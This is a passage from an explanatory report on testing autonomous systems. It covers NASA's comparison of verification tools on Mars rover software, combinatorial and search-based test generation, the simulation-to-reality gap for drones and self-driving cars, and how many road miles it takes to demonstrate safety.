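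Even within a use case, the new method may not account for all of the improvement. The partners who developed the tools usually supplied the measurements too, and no second team kept working in the old way for comparison. Engineers who spend three years on a system are likely to get faster at testing it even without a new method.

### What the experts thought

The project also asked experts for their opinions of the new tools. It chose nine demonstrations from the first five use cases, and 10 to 15 people filled in a questionnaire on each, with scores up to 7. The questionnaire covered eleven attitudes, including perceived usefulness, ease of use, trust, expected return on investment and the intention to use the tool. Kanak based it on the technology acceptance model, a standard way of studying why people adopt a technology.

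Most average scores were between 4 and 6. A demonstration of network intrusion detection for the traffic surveillance system scored above 5 on all eleven attitudes. Experts were more sceptical about using simulators to check the machine learning in the traffic cameras, for which most scores were below 5.

The procedure favoured high scores. Some respondents had worked on the tools, and before answering, respondents saw a summary of the measured improvements meant to "make them more convinced". Their opinions are therefore not independent evidence that the improvements were real.

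The answers were often inconsistent as well. Kanak checked them with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well answers to related questions agree, and set 0.7 as the acceptable minimum. In the questionnaire on network intrusion detection, only one of the eleven attitudes passed. Two had negative values, which happens when answers that should agree tend to go in opposite directions. Kanak suggests respondents may not have been concentrating, but still calls most of the questions "sufficiently reliable".

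Even a careful survey of this kind would measure acceptance, which is a poor guide to effectiveness. People may like a tool because it is easy to use and never notice the defects it misses, or they may dislike a tool that works. Mu-FRET, which helps engineers rewrite requirements in a formal language, scored only 3.82 for attitude towards using it. Yet when researchers formalised the engine controller's 14 requirements, they ended up with 42 and found significant ambiguities in the original wording.

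## Functional and integration testing: an experiment on Mars rover software

The VALU3S project had no control teams. A direct comparison needs several teams to search the same program for the same defects in the same number of hours. NASA ran such an experiment on software for a Mars rover. *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (Brat, Drusinsky and colleagues, 2004) reports that ordinary testing found fewer of the planted defects than two kinds of analysis tool. However, the testers had time only for functional testing, and many of the defects were of types the tools were suited to finding.

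### Functional testing step by step

Functional testing starts from the requirements. Suppose an automatic emergency brake is required to brake fully when the speed is between 10 and 60 km/h and the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds, and not to brake otherwise. The time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, so it is 1.5 seconds for an obstacle 15 metres away at a closing speed of 10 metres per second.

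1. Derive the cases. Speeds fall into three classes (below 10, 10 to 60, above 60) and times into two (below 1.5 seconds, and 1.5 or more), which gives six kinds of case.
2. Choose boundary values. Programmers easily write "less than" where they should have written "at most", and this mistake shows only at the edge of a class. The tester therefore picks 9, 10, 11, 59, 60 and 61 km/h and 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 seconds, which makes 18 combinations.
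3. Decide where to feed in the input. A system of this kind senses, decides and acts. The tester can give the camera software a picture, give the decision software a finished list of objects, or send the brakes a command. Only the picture exercises the whole chain, but the other two make it easier to locate a fault.
4. Judge each run with an oracle. The car must brake in four of the 18 runs (at 10, 11, 59 and 60 km/h with 1.4 seconds left) and must not brake in the other 14.

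The system may have boundaries that are not in the requirement. For example, a neural network may stop recognising pedestrians at a level of dusk that no engineer specified, and these 18 tests would miss that boundary.

Many requirements also lack such a clear oracle. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this partly by comparing versions of a driving system and partly by metamorphic testing, which checks whether a change in the input has the effect it should. For example, adding fog to a scene should not make the car drive faster. Neither check requires a definition of perfect driving, but comparing versions alone would miss a fault that both versions share.

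### Why components that pass can fail together

A component usually meets its requirements only under certain assumptions about its surroundings. Brat, in *Software Verification for Space Applications*, gives a rule for combining two components:

- Component 1 has property P whenever assumption A holds.
- Component 2 always makes A true.
- Therefore the two together have property P.

A component test checks the first line, because the tester supplies inputs that fit the assumption. Integration testing has to check the second.

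In January 2004, NASA's Spirit rover began rebooting repeatedly on Mars. Its file system reserved memory at start-up according to the number of stored files, including deleted ones, and after 18 Martian days it needed more memory than the rover had. Testing the file system with few files would have missed the fault, as would testing the flight software with plenty of memory. Before the landing, NASA had estimated that a coding error that shut down a rover for one night would cost $4.4 million, which is the $400 million cost of a rover divided by its planned 90 days.

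Some integration faults also depend on timing. Suppose a mapping module locks the map and then the rover's position, so that nothing else can change them while it works. A planning module locks the position first and then the map. Each module works correctly on its own, but if they start at nearly the same moment, each can lock what the other needs next, and both wait forever in a deadlock. Another timing fault is a data race, in which two parts of a program use the same variable at once and at least one of them changes it. An integration test may pass a thousand times before the timing that triggers either fault occurs.

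### The rover and the planted defects

K9 was an experimental rover at NASA's Ames Research Center. One of its programs, the Rover Executive, reads a plan and carries it out. A plan might require the rover to start a second drive within 10 seconds of finishing the first. The program has several threads (parts that run at the same time), so deadlocks and data races are a danger.

The original rover software had about 35,000 lines of C++, of which 9,600 provided the core functions. The tools couldn't analyse C++, so the researchers translated selected parts into 7,300 lines of Java and 4,500 lines of C. They took 12 real bugs from the developers' change logs and put them back in. One served as a training example and another was in code that never ran, which left ten: four deadlocks, one data race and five errors in carrying out plans.

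Each of four two-person teams used one method. After three days of training, they received three successive versions of the program, each with seven known defects. They had 16 hours for each version, or 96 person-hours per team in total. The participants reported every hour on how they had spent their time, and communicated with the organisers only through a mailing list so that nobody would accidentally give them hints.

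### How the teams worked

Two experienced NASA engineers did the testing. They skipped unit and integration testing because time was short and the components were hard to separate, and began with functional tests of the whole program. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about integration testing. The engineers wrote plans that might cause trouble, such as one with an end time before its start time. They also made the program print each plan's expected output, which served as an oracle, and ran the program on two operating systems to vary the timing of the threads.

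The runtime analysis team used two tools that observe a running program. JPaX records which locks each thread takes and warns if two threads take the same locks in opposite orders, even if no deadlock occurs in that run. DBRover checks a run against logical formulas, such as "whenever drive 1 ends, drive 2 starts within 10 seconds". The team used DBRover less than the organisers had asked because reading the output of a short plan took less work than writing formulas for it.

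The model checking team used Java PathFinder, which explores the orders in which threads can take their steps. There are so many of these orders that the team had to simplify the program's treatment of time. The simplification they were given allowed arbitrary clock readings, which led the tool to report errors that couldn't happen in reality. The team replaced it with a clock that only moves forward, which reduced the false alarms but could have hidden real errors.

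The static analysis team used PolySpace Verifier, which examines C code without running it and marks each risky operation as safe, faulty, unreachable or uncertain. The team worked on a different version of the program with different planted errors, so Brat and colleagues left its results out of the comparison.

### Defects, false alarms and set-up

The results for four of the planted defects show the differences most clearly:

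| Planted defect | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtle deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in all three versions | Found only in the last version |

The testers also missed two plan errors that appeared only with malformed plans. They had tried writing such plans, but not systematically. In total, they missed at least five of the ten planted defects, so their effectiveness was at most 50%. The runtime analysis team did best on plan errors, and the model checking team found almost all the known defects.

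False alarms were rare in testing (two) and runtime analysis (one), and all three came from misunderstandings of how the program should behave. JPaX itself gave none. Model checking produced more, although the number fell from version to version. The static analysis team reported many false errors and missed some obvious real ones. Long runs of its tool, PolySpace, usually took eight hours, and at least one took 23. But sorting through the warnings made the team read the code closely, and they found four unplanned errors of a kind that PolySpace can't normally detect.

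Model checking and runtime analysis took more preparation for the first version than for later ones, so in a long project the initial preparation could serve many rounds of checking. The testers spent little time working out the causes of failures, which left more of this work to the organisers. This was partly because a functional test shows only the wrong result, while a model checker also shows the steps that led to it.

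### Small teams and planted defects

Only one team used each method, so it's impossible to separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. One member of the runtime analysis team read code so well that his or her understanding "rivaled that of the developer". The team also found many plan errors by comparing printed output with expected results, just as the testers did. So some of the credit for the errors this team found belongs to its members and to ordinary testing. Two of the researchers also had a stake in the outcome, since Klaus Havelund had co-developed JPaX and Doron Drusinsky had developed DBRover.

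The planted defects may have biased the comparison in both directions. The developers had already found them, so Brat and colleagues expected them to be relatively easy to detect with traditional methods. But five of the ten were deadlocks or data races, which JPaX and Java PathFinder are particularly suited to finding. A program whose defects were mostly wrong calculations might have produced a different ranking.

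The teams also reported 18 defects that nobody had planted. The model checking team found only two of these, both of which other teams also reported. The testing and runtime analysis teams found many, with little overlap. Brat and colleagues excluded all 18 because they couldn't tell which reports described the same bug. The exclusion is understandable, but it removes more reports than there were planted defects. If most of the 18 were distinct, model checking's lead over testing could shrink or disappear.

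The best-supported finding is that tools built to find timing faults find them better than functional tests do. An earlier NASA project supports this. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used a model checker on spacecraft software and found five timing faults, which the developers agreed testing would have missed. However, program size limits model checking. According to Tech Briefs, Java PathFinder suits programs of under 10,000 lines, although it has found errors in some of up to 100,000. Writing formal specifications for space systems is also difficult and takes considerable expertise (Chien, 2022).

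Testing and model checking have since become more closely linked. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the model checker of that name, describes how the tool turns the errors it finds into tests that engineers can run. The tool has competed with dedicated test generators at Test-Comp, a contest for general software.

### Combination coverage

Unsystematic test selection can miss cases, as the testers' malformed plans show. In combinatorial testing, testers choose tests so that every combination of a few conditions occurs at least once. This suits integration testing because many faults appear only when two or more conditions coincide, such as heavy rain and a parked van that hides a pedestrian.

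Suppose a driving scenario has 10 parameters with 4 possible values each:

all combinations = 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

pairs of values = 45 pairs of parameters × 4² = 720

triples of values = 120 triples of parameters × 4³ = 7,680

A single test sets all ten parameters, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. Covering every pair takes at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 tests, and covering every triple takes at least 7,680 ÷ 120 = 64. Real suites are usually larger because some combinations inevitably repeat, but they still have far fewer than a million tests.

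NIST, the US standards institute, recommends this measure partly because code coverage doesn't apply to many learned components. For those components, it may be the only way to judge whether the tests are adequate. But tests with 100% pair coverage can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, or a value that isn't on the list, such as 50 km/h when the four listed speeds are 20, 40, 60 and 80 km/h.

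In *ComOpT*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used combinatorial testing on the Apollo 6 driving system and found dangerous driving patterns and failures to make simple right turns.

### Combinations against search

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two prototypes of an emergency brake in simulation, with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. They compared combinatorial tests with random tests and a genetic algorithm. The algorithm simulates 40 initial scenarios and favours those with the shortest time to collision. It then recombines and alters these for five generations. Six runs made up one set of roughly 1,000 tests.

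A collision counted as a failure. The five types were hitting the vehicle in front and hitting either of the two pedestrians with the front or the side of the car. The crash rates below are calculated from the published counts. Search and random testing each had ten sets per brake.

| Method | Tests per set | Crash rate, brake 1 | Crash types per set, brake 1 | Crash rate, brake 2 | Crash types per set, brake 2 |
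|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | About 1,000 | 19.9% | 2–5 | 42.1% | 3–4 |
| Random | 978 | 4.0% | 2–4 | 3.5% | 3–4 |
| All pairs | 978 | 3.7% | 4 | 7.9% | 5 |
| All triples | 21,418 | 8.6% | 5 | 8.9% | 5 |

Search caused by far the most crashes per test, but hundreds of them may come from a single fault, because the algorithm generates new scenarios from dangerous ones. Klück and colleagues didn't trace the crashes back to faults. The number of crash types is probably a better measure of effectiveness, and the combinatorial suites scored higher on it.

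The clearest case is the frontal collision with the second pedestrian on brake 2. Search and random testing never produced it in over 19,000 combined tests, while the suite of all triples produced it 286 times. But the suite of all pairs produced it only once, and Klück and colleagues ran just one such suite, so the pairs suite's full score of five types depends on a single crash.

The triples suite's advantage on brake 1 is less convincing. Two of its 21,418 tests ended in a crash with the vehicle in front, compared with five of the 9,957 tests in the ten search sets combined. Search was about five times as likely per test to produce this crash, although the numbers of crashes are too small for this ratio to be reliable. The triples suite found all five types partly because it was about 22 times as large as a normal set.

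Higher coverage also didn't mean more failures. Search had the highest crash rate but the lowest coverage, at about 75% of pairs and 30% of triples. Random testing covered 80% of pairs and 34% of triples, and the pairs suite covered all pairs and 42% of triples.

Klück and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. They suggest that search may suit development, when a team wants to find failures quickly, and that combinatorial testing may suit a final assessment. Their scenarios left out differences in roads and traffic infrastructure, and they didn't check the simulated crashes against real cars.

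### Competitions between test tools

More recent comparisons include competitions in which organisers evaluate rival tools on the same task. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (Klikovits and Riccio, 2023) describes a contest at SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing, in which six test generators tried to make two driving programs fail. The organisers scored the tools on their ability to cause failures and on the diversity of those failures, so a tool couldn't win by repeating one failure.

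In the 2025 drone competition, tools placed obstacles in the path of a drone flown by autopilot to cause a crash or an unsafe flight. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) reports that its own tool, a random generator with a filter, was the overall winner at SBFT and at ICST, a software testing conference. A simplified simulator, about ten times faster than the detailed one, first estimates the drone's path. The tool runs the detailed simulation only if the drone seems likely to come too close to an obstacle.

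Suppose one random test in 100 is dangerous. Without the filter, finding one takes about 100 detailed runs. With a perfect filter, it takes 100 fast runs, which take as long as 10 detailed ones, plus one detailed run to confirm the result, for a total equivalent to 11 detailed runs. A fast filter can therefore make random testing competitive, but it discards any test whose danger appears only in the detailed simulator. The contest continued in 2026, when ICST invited tools to compete there or at SBFT, with separate rankings.

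ICST also held a competition for self-driving cars in 2025, but its tools selected existing tests instead of generating new ones. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools with a random selector on 36 test suites containing 32,580 tests. The tools could learn from 80% of each suite and had to pick tests likely to fail from the other 20%. The table gives averages per suite. Its last column is an estimate, based on an average of 181 available tests per suite, of which about 38% would fail.

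| Tool | Tests selected | Share that failed | Simulation time per failing test | Estimated share of all failing tests found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 | 80% |
| DRVN | 14 | 74% | 73 | 15% |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 | 56% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 | 36% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 | 46% |
| Random | 88 | 38% | 156 | 49% |

ITS4SDC did best on both published measures of cost-effectiveness. DRVN was nearly as efficient, but it selected so few tests that it probably missed about 85% of the failures. The competition did not measure the share of failures missed, so a team that looked only at the published scores could choose a tool that saves simulation time but misses most failures.

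Small differences in such scores may also be due to chance. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) point out in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* that repeating a test can produce a different outcome, even in the same simulator.

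## Simulation compared with physical tests of drones and cars

Most of the crashes counted in the previous section happened in simulators, and Klück and colleagues didn't check theirs against real cars. The usefulness of such results depends on how many real defects a simulation can reproduce and how many simulated failures would also happen to the real machine. Evidence from drones and cars suggests that simulation reproduces errors in control code well but errors in perception badly.

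The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the matching real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it misleads testers. The simulator can produce failures that wouldn't happen in reality, and engineers then spend time on false alarms caused by faults in the simulator. It can also miss real failures, which gives testers false confidence in the system.

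### What each step adds

Suppose a car brakes too late for a pedestrian at dusk. Whether a test can reveal this depends on the cause and on how much of the car is physical rather than simulated.

| Set-up | What is real | A cause of late braking that it can reveal | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop (MIL) | Nothing | The braking formula reacts too late | Models of the car and the road |
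| Software in the loop (SIL) | The code | The code mixes up metres and feet | A simulator that supplies everything the code reads |
| Hardware in the loop (HIL) | The code and the control unit | The processor sends the command 0.2 seconds late | A test bench and a control unit for each parallel run |
| Vehicle in the loop (ViL) | The whole vehicle, in partly or fully simulated surroundings | The brakes respond more slowly than the model assumed | A vehicle, a safe place to run it, staff and position tracking |
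| Track or road | The vehicle and its surroundings | The camera doesn't pick out a dark coat | Props or people, travel, weather and danger |

At 54 km/h, the car travels 3 metres during the 0.2-second delay in the third row. A SIL test on a fast office computer would not show that delay.

HIL tests are also slower than SIL tests. The developers of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, run their automated simulated tests with the clock set ten times faster than real time. A real control unit runs in real time, so an hour of simulated driving takes an hour. Teams can run many SIL tests at once on rented computers, but each parallel HIL test needs its own control unit.

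Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing is particularly useful for neural networks, because the network in the car may differ from the one that passed the earlier tests. Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, described adapting networks for deployment by storing their numbers less precisely, removing connections, or training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. They then repeat the simulation tests, since any of these changes can alter what the network recognises.

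The names of the steps don't specify exactly what is simulated. A HIL test, for example, may use artificial camera images, in which case passing it doesn't show that the camera works. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues therefore divide a test set-up into six components: the road and weather, other road users, perception, localisation (working out where the car is), the vehicle's motion, and the control unit with its software.

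Testers can also test the software on images recorded during real drives, without using a real car. However, *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a test quickly becomes unrealistic once the car leaves the recorded path. If the software steers left where the original driver went straight, the recording still shows the view from the original lane.

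### Old drone bugs in a simulator

More than a million vehicles use ArduPilot, whose *Simulation* page says that crashing simulated planes "is a lot cheaper than crashing real ones". This is a good argument for simulation only if simulated planes crash for the same reasons as real ones.

*Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) classifies past bugs in ArduPilot by what it takes to trigger or observe them. The researchers started with 29,081 changes made to the project before October 2017. A script selected changes to the control programs for copters, planes and rovers whose descriptions contained "bug" or "fix", and removed those that seemed to concern matters such as documentation. This left 333 changes. Two researchers independently judged whether each one fixed a relevant bug, and a third person settled their disagreements, which left 228 bugs to classify.

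| The bug appears only with | Bugs | Share of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 | 4% |
| Several events at once | 13 | 6% |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 | 10% |
| A particular configuration | 81 | 36% |

The first three rows cover at most 45 bugs, because some may be counted twice. So at least 183 bugs (80%) needed no hardware, special surroundings or simultaneous events. The researchers had expected most bugs to be hard to reproduce in simulation.

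One of the simpler bugs came from a forgotten "break" statement, which normally ends one branch of a program. Without it, a copter that received the command to release its parachute also started a motor test and armed itself. Sending the commands to disarm the copter and then release its parachute is enough to reveal the bug in simulation.

Of the ten bugs that needed hardware, four affected only lights and sounds, which a more detailed simulator could include. Five were in code for particular devices, and one appeared only on hardware with little memory. Moving from SIL to HIL would therefore have exposed few additional bugs. Testing more configurations would have exposed far more, since over a third of the bugs never appear if the simulator runs only with its default settings.

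These figures show which bugs simulation could reproduce, not how effective it is at finding them, because a tester would still have to think of sending the parachute command to a disarmed copter, for example. Timperley and colleagues classified most bugs by reading the changes to the code and ran the faulty version only in some cases. Two researchers disagreed on more than 150 of about 1,600 labels, and a third person settled the disagreements.

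The sample is probably biased towards simulation too. It contains only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, and simple bugs are easier to notice and fix. It also leaves out ArduPilot's shared libraries, which probably contain much of the code that handles sensor readings, and the surroundings matter more for that code. ArduPilot's control design is fairly simple, so the 80% figure can't be applied to a car that recognises pedestrians with a neural network.

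Simulation can reproduce some expensive failures. After the ExoMars lander crashed in October 2016, at a cost of about $350 million, investigators recreated the circumstances in a simulator, and the simulated lander also crashed.

### Simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked simulated results with a real self-driving car. They wrote the scenarios and safety requirements in a formal language, and software used these to generate and simulate test cases. They then selected seven cases and staged them on a track, for a total of 23 runs.

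| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 23 |

The table gives three error rates:

false alarms among simulated failures = 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5%

track failures among simulated passes = 1 ÷ 15 = 6.7%

misses among all track failures = 1 ÷ 6 = 16.7%

The third rate depends on which cases the researchers chose. About a third of their track runs repeated simulated failures, while in ordinary testing most simulated runs pass. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 scenarios and 50 fail. At the rates above, about 31 of the 50 failures would also fail on the track, and so would about 63 of the 950 passes. The simulator would have missed about two thirds of the real failures. This estimate is pessimistic if the researchers deliberately chose passes that came close to failing.

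There were also only eight runs, so the true share of simulated failures that are real could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Even this range is too narrow, because several runs repeated the same case and so weren't independent.

Simulation still helped show which scenarios were worth testing on the track. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. If half a day is four hours and all eight people stayed, set-up took 32 person-hours and each run took about 1.3 more. Replaying scenarios that had failed in simulation produced an unsafe run every 1.6 attempts, or about 2 person-hours after set-up, compared with one in 15 attempts, or about 19 person-hours, for scenarios that had passed.

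### Unstable results and disagreeing simulators

Repeated simulations of the same case also varied in Fremont and colleagues' study. This affects how to read the table, because chance alone can make a simulation and a track run disagree. Suppose a scenario ends in a collision half the time, both in the simulator and on the track. The simulator is then perfect, yet one simulated run and one track run will give different results half the time:

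probability of disagreement = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

Some of the four mismatches on the track may therefore have causes other than the simulator's lack of realism. For a similar reason, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues treat unstable simulator results as a separate problem from the reality gap. To tell the two apart, testers have to repeat each scenario several times in both simulation and physical tests and compare the failure rates.

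Changing the simulator can also change the result. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg and colleagues, 2020) repeated a study of driver assistance testing in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, both of which model the physics of driving. It concluded that two simulators of the same thing are not interchangeable. The 2026 review also cites several studies in which simulators gave different results for the same driver assistance system.

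*Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes a method called digital siblings, which runs lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and gives priority to failures that occur in both. The pair predicted failures on a digital twin of the vehicle better than either simulator did alone. But the digital twin is also a simulation, so the experiment couldn't detect an error shared by all three simulations.

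### Small cars on matching tracks

Crashing full-size cars is expensive, so some researchers use model cars with real cameras. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a small physical car with its digital twin and found important differences, even though the twin was a faithful copy. They also identified tests that didn't need a physical run, either because the simulated result carried over to the real car or because the driving software's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict the real car's behavior.

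In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) added two set-ups between simulation and fully physical testing. In their vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a physical model car drove around a room while its software received only simulated images. In mixed reality, the software received the real camera or depth image with virtual objects, such as obstacles, inserted. Both set-ups required four motion-capture cameras around the track, which measured the car's position about 100 times a second to keep the virtual world aligned with the real one.

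The researchers tested a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, and a modular system with separate programs for detecting obstacles with a laser depth sensor, planning a path and controlling the car. Each system drove an easy course, a hard course with obstacles on or just after a bend, and a course in an unfamiliar room. The table shows the runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

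| System and course | Real | SIL | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

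The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the SIL car in 5 of 29, but none of the simulated failures occurred in a combination of system and course where the real car failed. The simulator therefore produced five false alarms and missed all seven real failures. Comparing only the overall failure rates would hide these errors because the totals are similar.

The neural network's false alarms on the hard course probably came from the simulated images. The researchers had trained the network only on real images, and the simulated ones scored 0.21 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Mixed-reality images, in which the real camera supplies most of each picture, scored 0.93. In the new room, by contrast, the real background caused network errors that the simulator didn't reproduce.

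For the modular system, the researchers could isolate the cause by giving the planner the exact positions of the obstacles instead of the sensor's estimates. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded. The planner and controls were therefore adequate, and the real failures came from obstacle detection. These failures did not appear in simulation because the simulator supplied clean depth data.

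The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate. With the same throttle commands, the distance travelled differed from the real car's by 30%, and the radius of left turns by 45%. Using the real vehicle almost eliminated these errors. Yet the neural network still failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs on the hard course, so realistic motion didn't help while the images remained artificial.

Some differences between the set-ups are more certain than others. If the real and simulated cars failed equally often on average, chance would produce a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 about 8% of the time, and one as uneven as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 less than 1% of the time. The difference between vehicle in the loop and mixed reality on the modular system's hard course (2 failures against 4) could easily be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that their simple simulator and model car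 may have exaggerated the gap, although they expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size cars.

These results are consistent with those of the ArduPilot study. Most of the ArduPilot bugs were mistakes in how the software responded to commands, which a simulator can issue exactly. The model cars failed because of errors in perception, which is much harder to simulate. Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* likewise said that a simulation adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception.

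### Whether the gap has narrowed

Researchers have recently put much work into making simulated sensor data more realistic. Some methods alter simulated images to look like photographs. Others generate new images or traffic scenes with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. A third approach, neural rendering, reconstructs a real scene from recordings and shows it from new viewpoints. One form, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs.

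Of the 179 studies in the 2026 review that try to reduce the gap, 41 generate or alter content in these ways. Another 56 connect real equipment to the simulation, an older approach that remains more common.

According to Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, generated images can contain visible flaws and invented details, take longer to compute, and do nothing to correct the car's motion. Errors in the images can also invalidate a test. If the generator removes a pedestrian while making a street look more realistic, a car that drives straight on has responded correctly to the image, but the test records a failure. The developers in *In the Driver's Seat* said that materials, reflections and deformation are still difficult even with Gaussian splatting. They thought that such techniques narrow the gap between simulation and reality but do not close it.

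The gap between simulated and real images has probably narrowed, but it isn't clear how much this has improved test results. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 107 compare sensor data or what the software recognises in it, and only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. More realistic images may have no effect on whether the car stops. The results from 2020 and 2025 can't show a trend because one study used a full-size car and the other a model car. A fair test would repeat Fremont and colleagues' track experiment with an old and a new simulator and count the false alarms and misses of each.

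Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) argue in *AutonomyLens* that current drone simulators don't adequately support conditions that develop during a flight, such as gusts of wind or a weakening satellite signal. They also describe set-up work that takes a week. Practitioners they interviewed thought automation could reduce validation effort by 50% to 80%, but *AutonomyLens* is an early design and has no results yet.

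### Many cheap runs against a few real ones

The argument for simulation is that the volume of testing makes up for its flaws. Waymo had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles by 2021, according to Zhong and colleagues. Testers can simulate a child running into the road without endangering anyone, and repeat the scenario after every software update. They can also tolerate many false alarms, because checking each one on a track takes only a few person-hours.

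The reply is that more runs reduce random errors but not errors that every run has in common. Suppose a car fails a certain manoeuvre 2% of the time in reality, but only 1% of the time in a simulator that makes pedestrians too easy to see. The typical error of the estimated failure rate is

typical error = √(bias² + q(1 − q) ÷ n)

where the bias is the difference between the simulated and real failure rates, q is the failure rate in the set-up used, and n is the number of runs. A hundred simulated runs give a typical error of 1.4 percentage points. A million runs give 1.0, and no number of runs can reduce it further, because the bias remains.

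Track runs have no such bias if the track represents the road well, so only the second term remains. With 50 runs, the typical error is 2.0 percentage points, worse than the flawed simulator's. With 196 runs, it is 1.0, which matches the simulator's lowest possible error. At 1.3 person-hours per run, 196 runs would take about 250 person-hours. In this example, a team should trust the simulator more if it can do only 50 track runs, but should trust the track if it can do 1,000. For much rarer failures, a team can't do enough track runs, and a biased estimate may be the only one available.

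However, the team doesn't know the bias in advance, and more runs in the same simulator can't reveal it. The modular car passed all eight SIL runs on the hard course because its simulated depth sensor produced cleaner data than a real one, and it would probably have passed 8,000 runs for the same reason. A second simulator helps only if its sensor model has different errors.

Teams therefore need some physical runs to measure the simulator's errors. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco suggest replaying critical cases and failures found in software-in-the-loop (SIL) simulation with a real vehicle or in mixed reality. These replays find real failures efficiently and expose false alarms, but replaying only simulated failures can't reveal real failures that the simulation missed. To find those, teams also have to replay a random sample of the scenarios that the simulated car passed, even though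 most of those runs will find nothing.

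## Road miles and accelerated testing of self-driving cars

Physical driving avoids a simulator's errors, but serious crashes are so rare that a fleet must cover hundreds of millions of miles to prove that it has fewer of them than human drivers. Researchers can reduce this distance mainly by making dangerous situations more frequent in the tests or by counting evidence gathered before the tests began. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven far enough to support firm conclusions about injuries, but not about deaths.

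### The cost of proof by driving

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of R per mile, whatever happened on earlier miles. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − R)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Rn)

If no death occurs, the team wants to claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R. The distance must be so long that a car with rate R would have had a probability of only 1 − C of completing it without a death. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C gives

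n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R

For 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so

n = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, made this calculation well known. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance.

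Showing that the car is 20% safer than human drivers would take the same fleet far longer, about 5 billion miles or 227 years. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43. The difference of 11 is barely large enough to rule out chance at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

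Even a car safer than human drivers would often fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. The test is designed so that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

After one death, the team can continue, but it needs more miles. It now has to find the distance over which a car with rate R would have a 5% chance of causing no more than one death:

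e^(−Rn) × (1 + Rn) = 0.05, so Rn ≈ 4.74 and n ≈ 435 million miles

The death therefore adds 160 million miles, or more than seven years for the fleet of 100.

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), road testing supports a reliability claim only if the cars ran the same software version throughout. If the fleet of 100 gets an update every three months, the cars drive about 5.5 million miles on each version, which is 2% of the distance needed.

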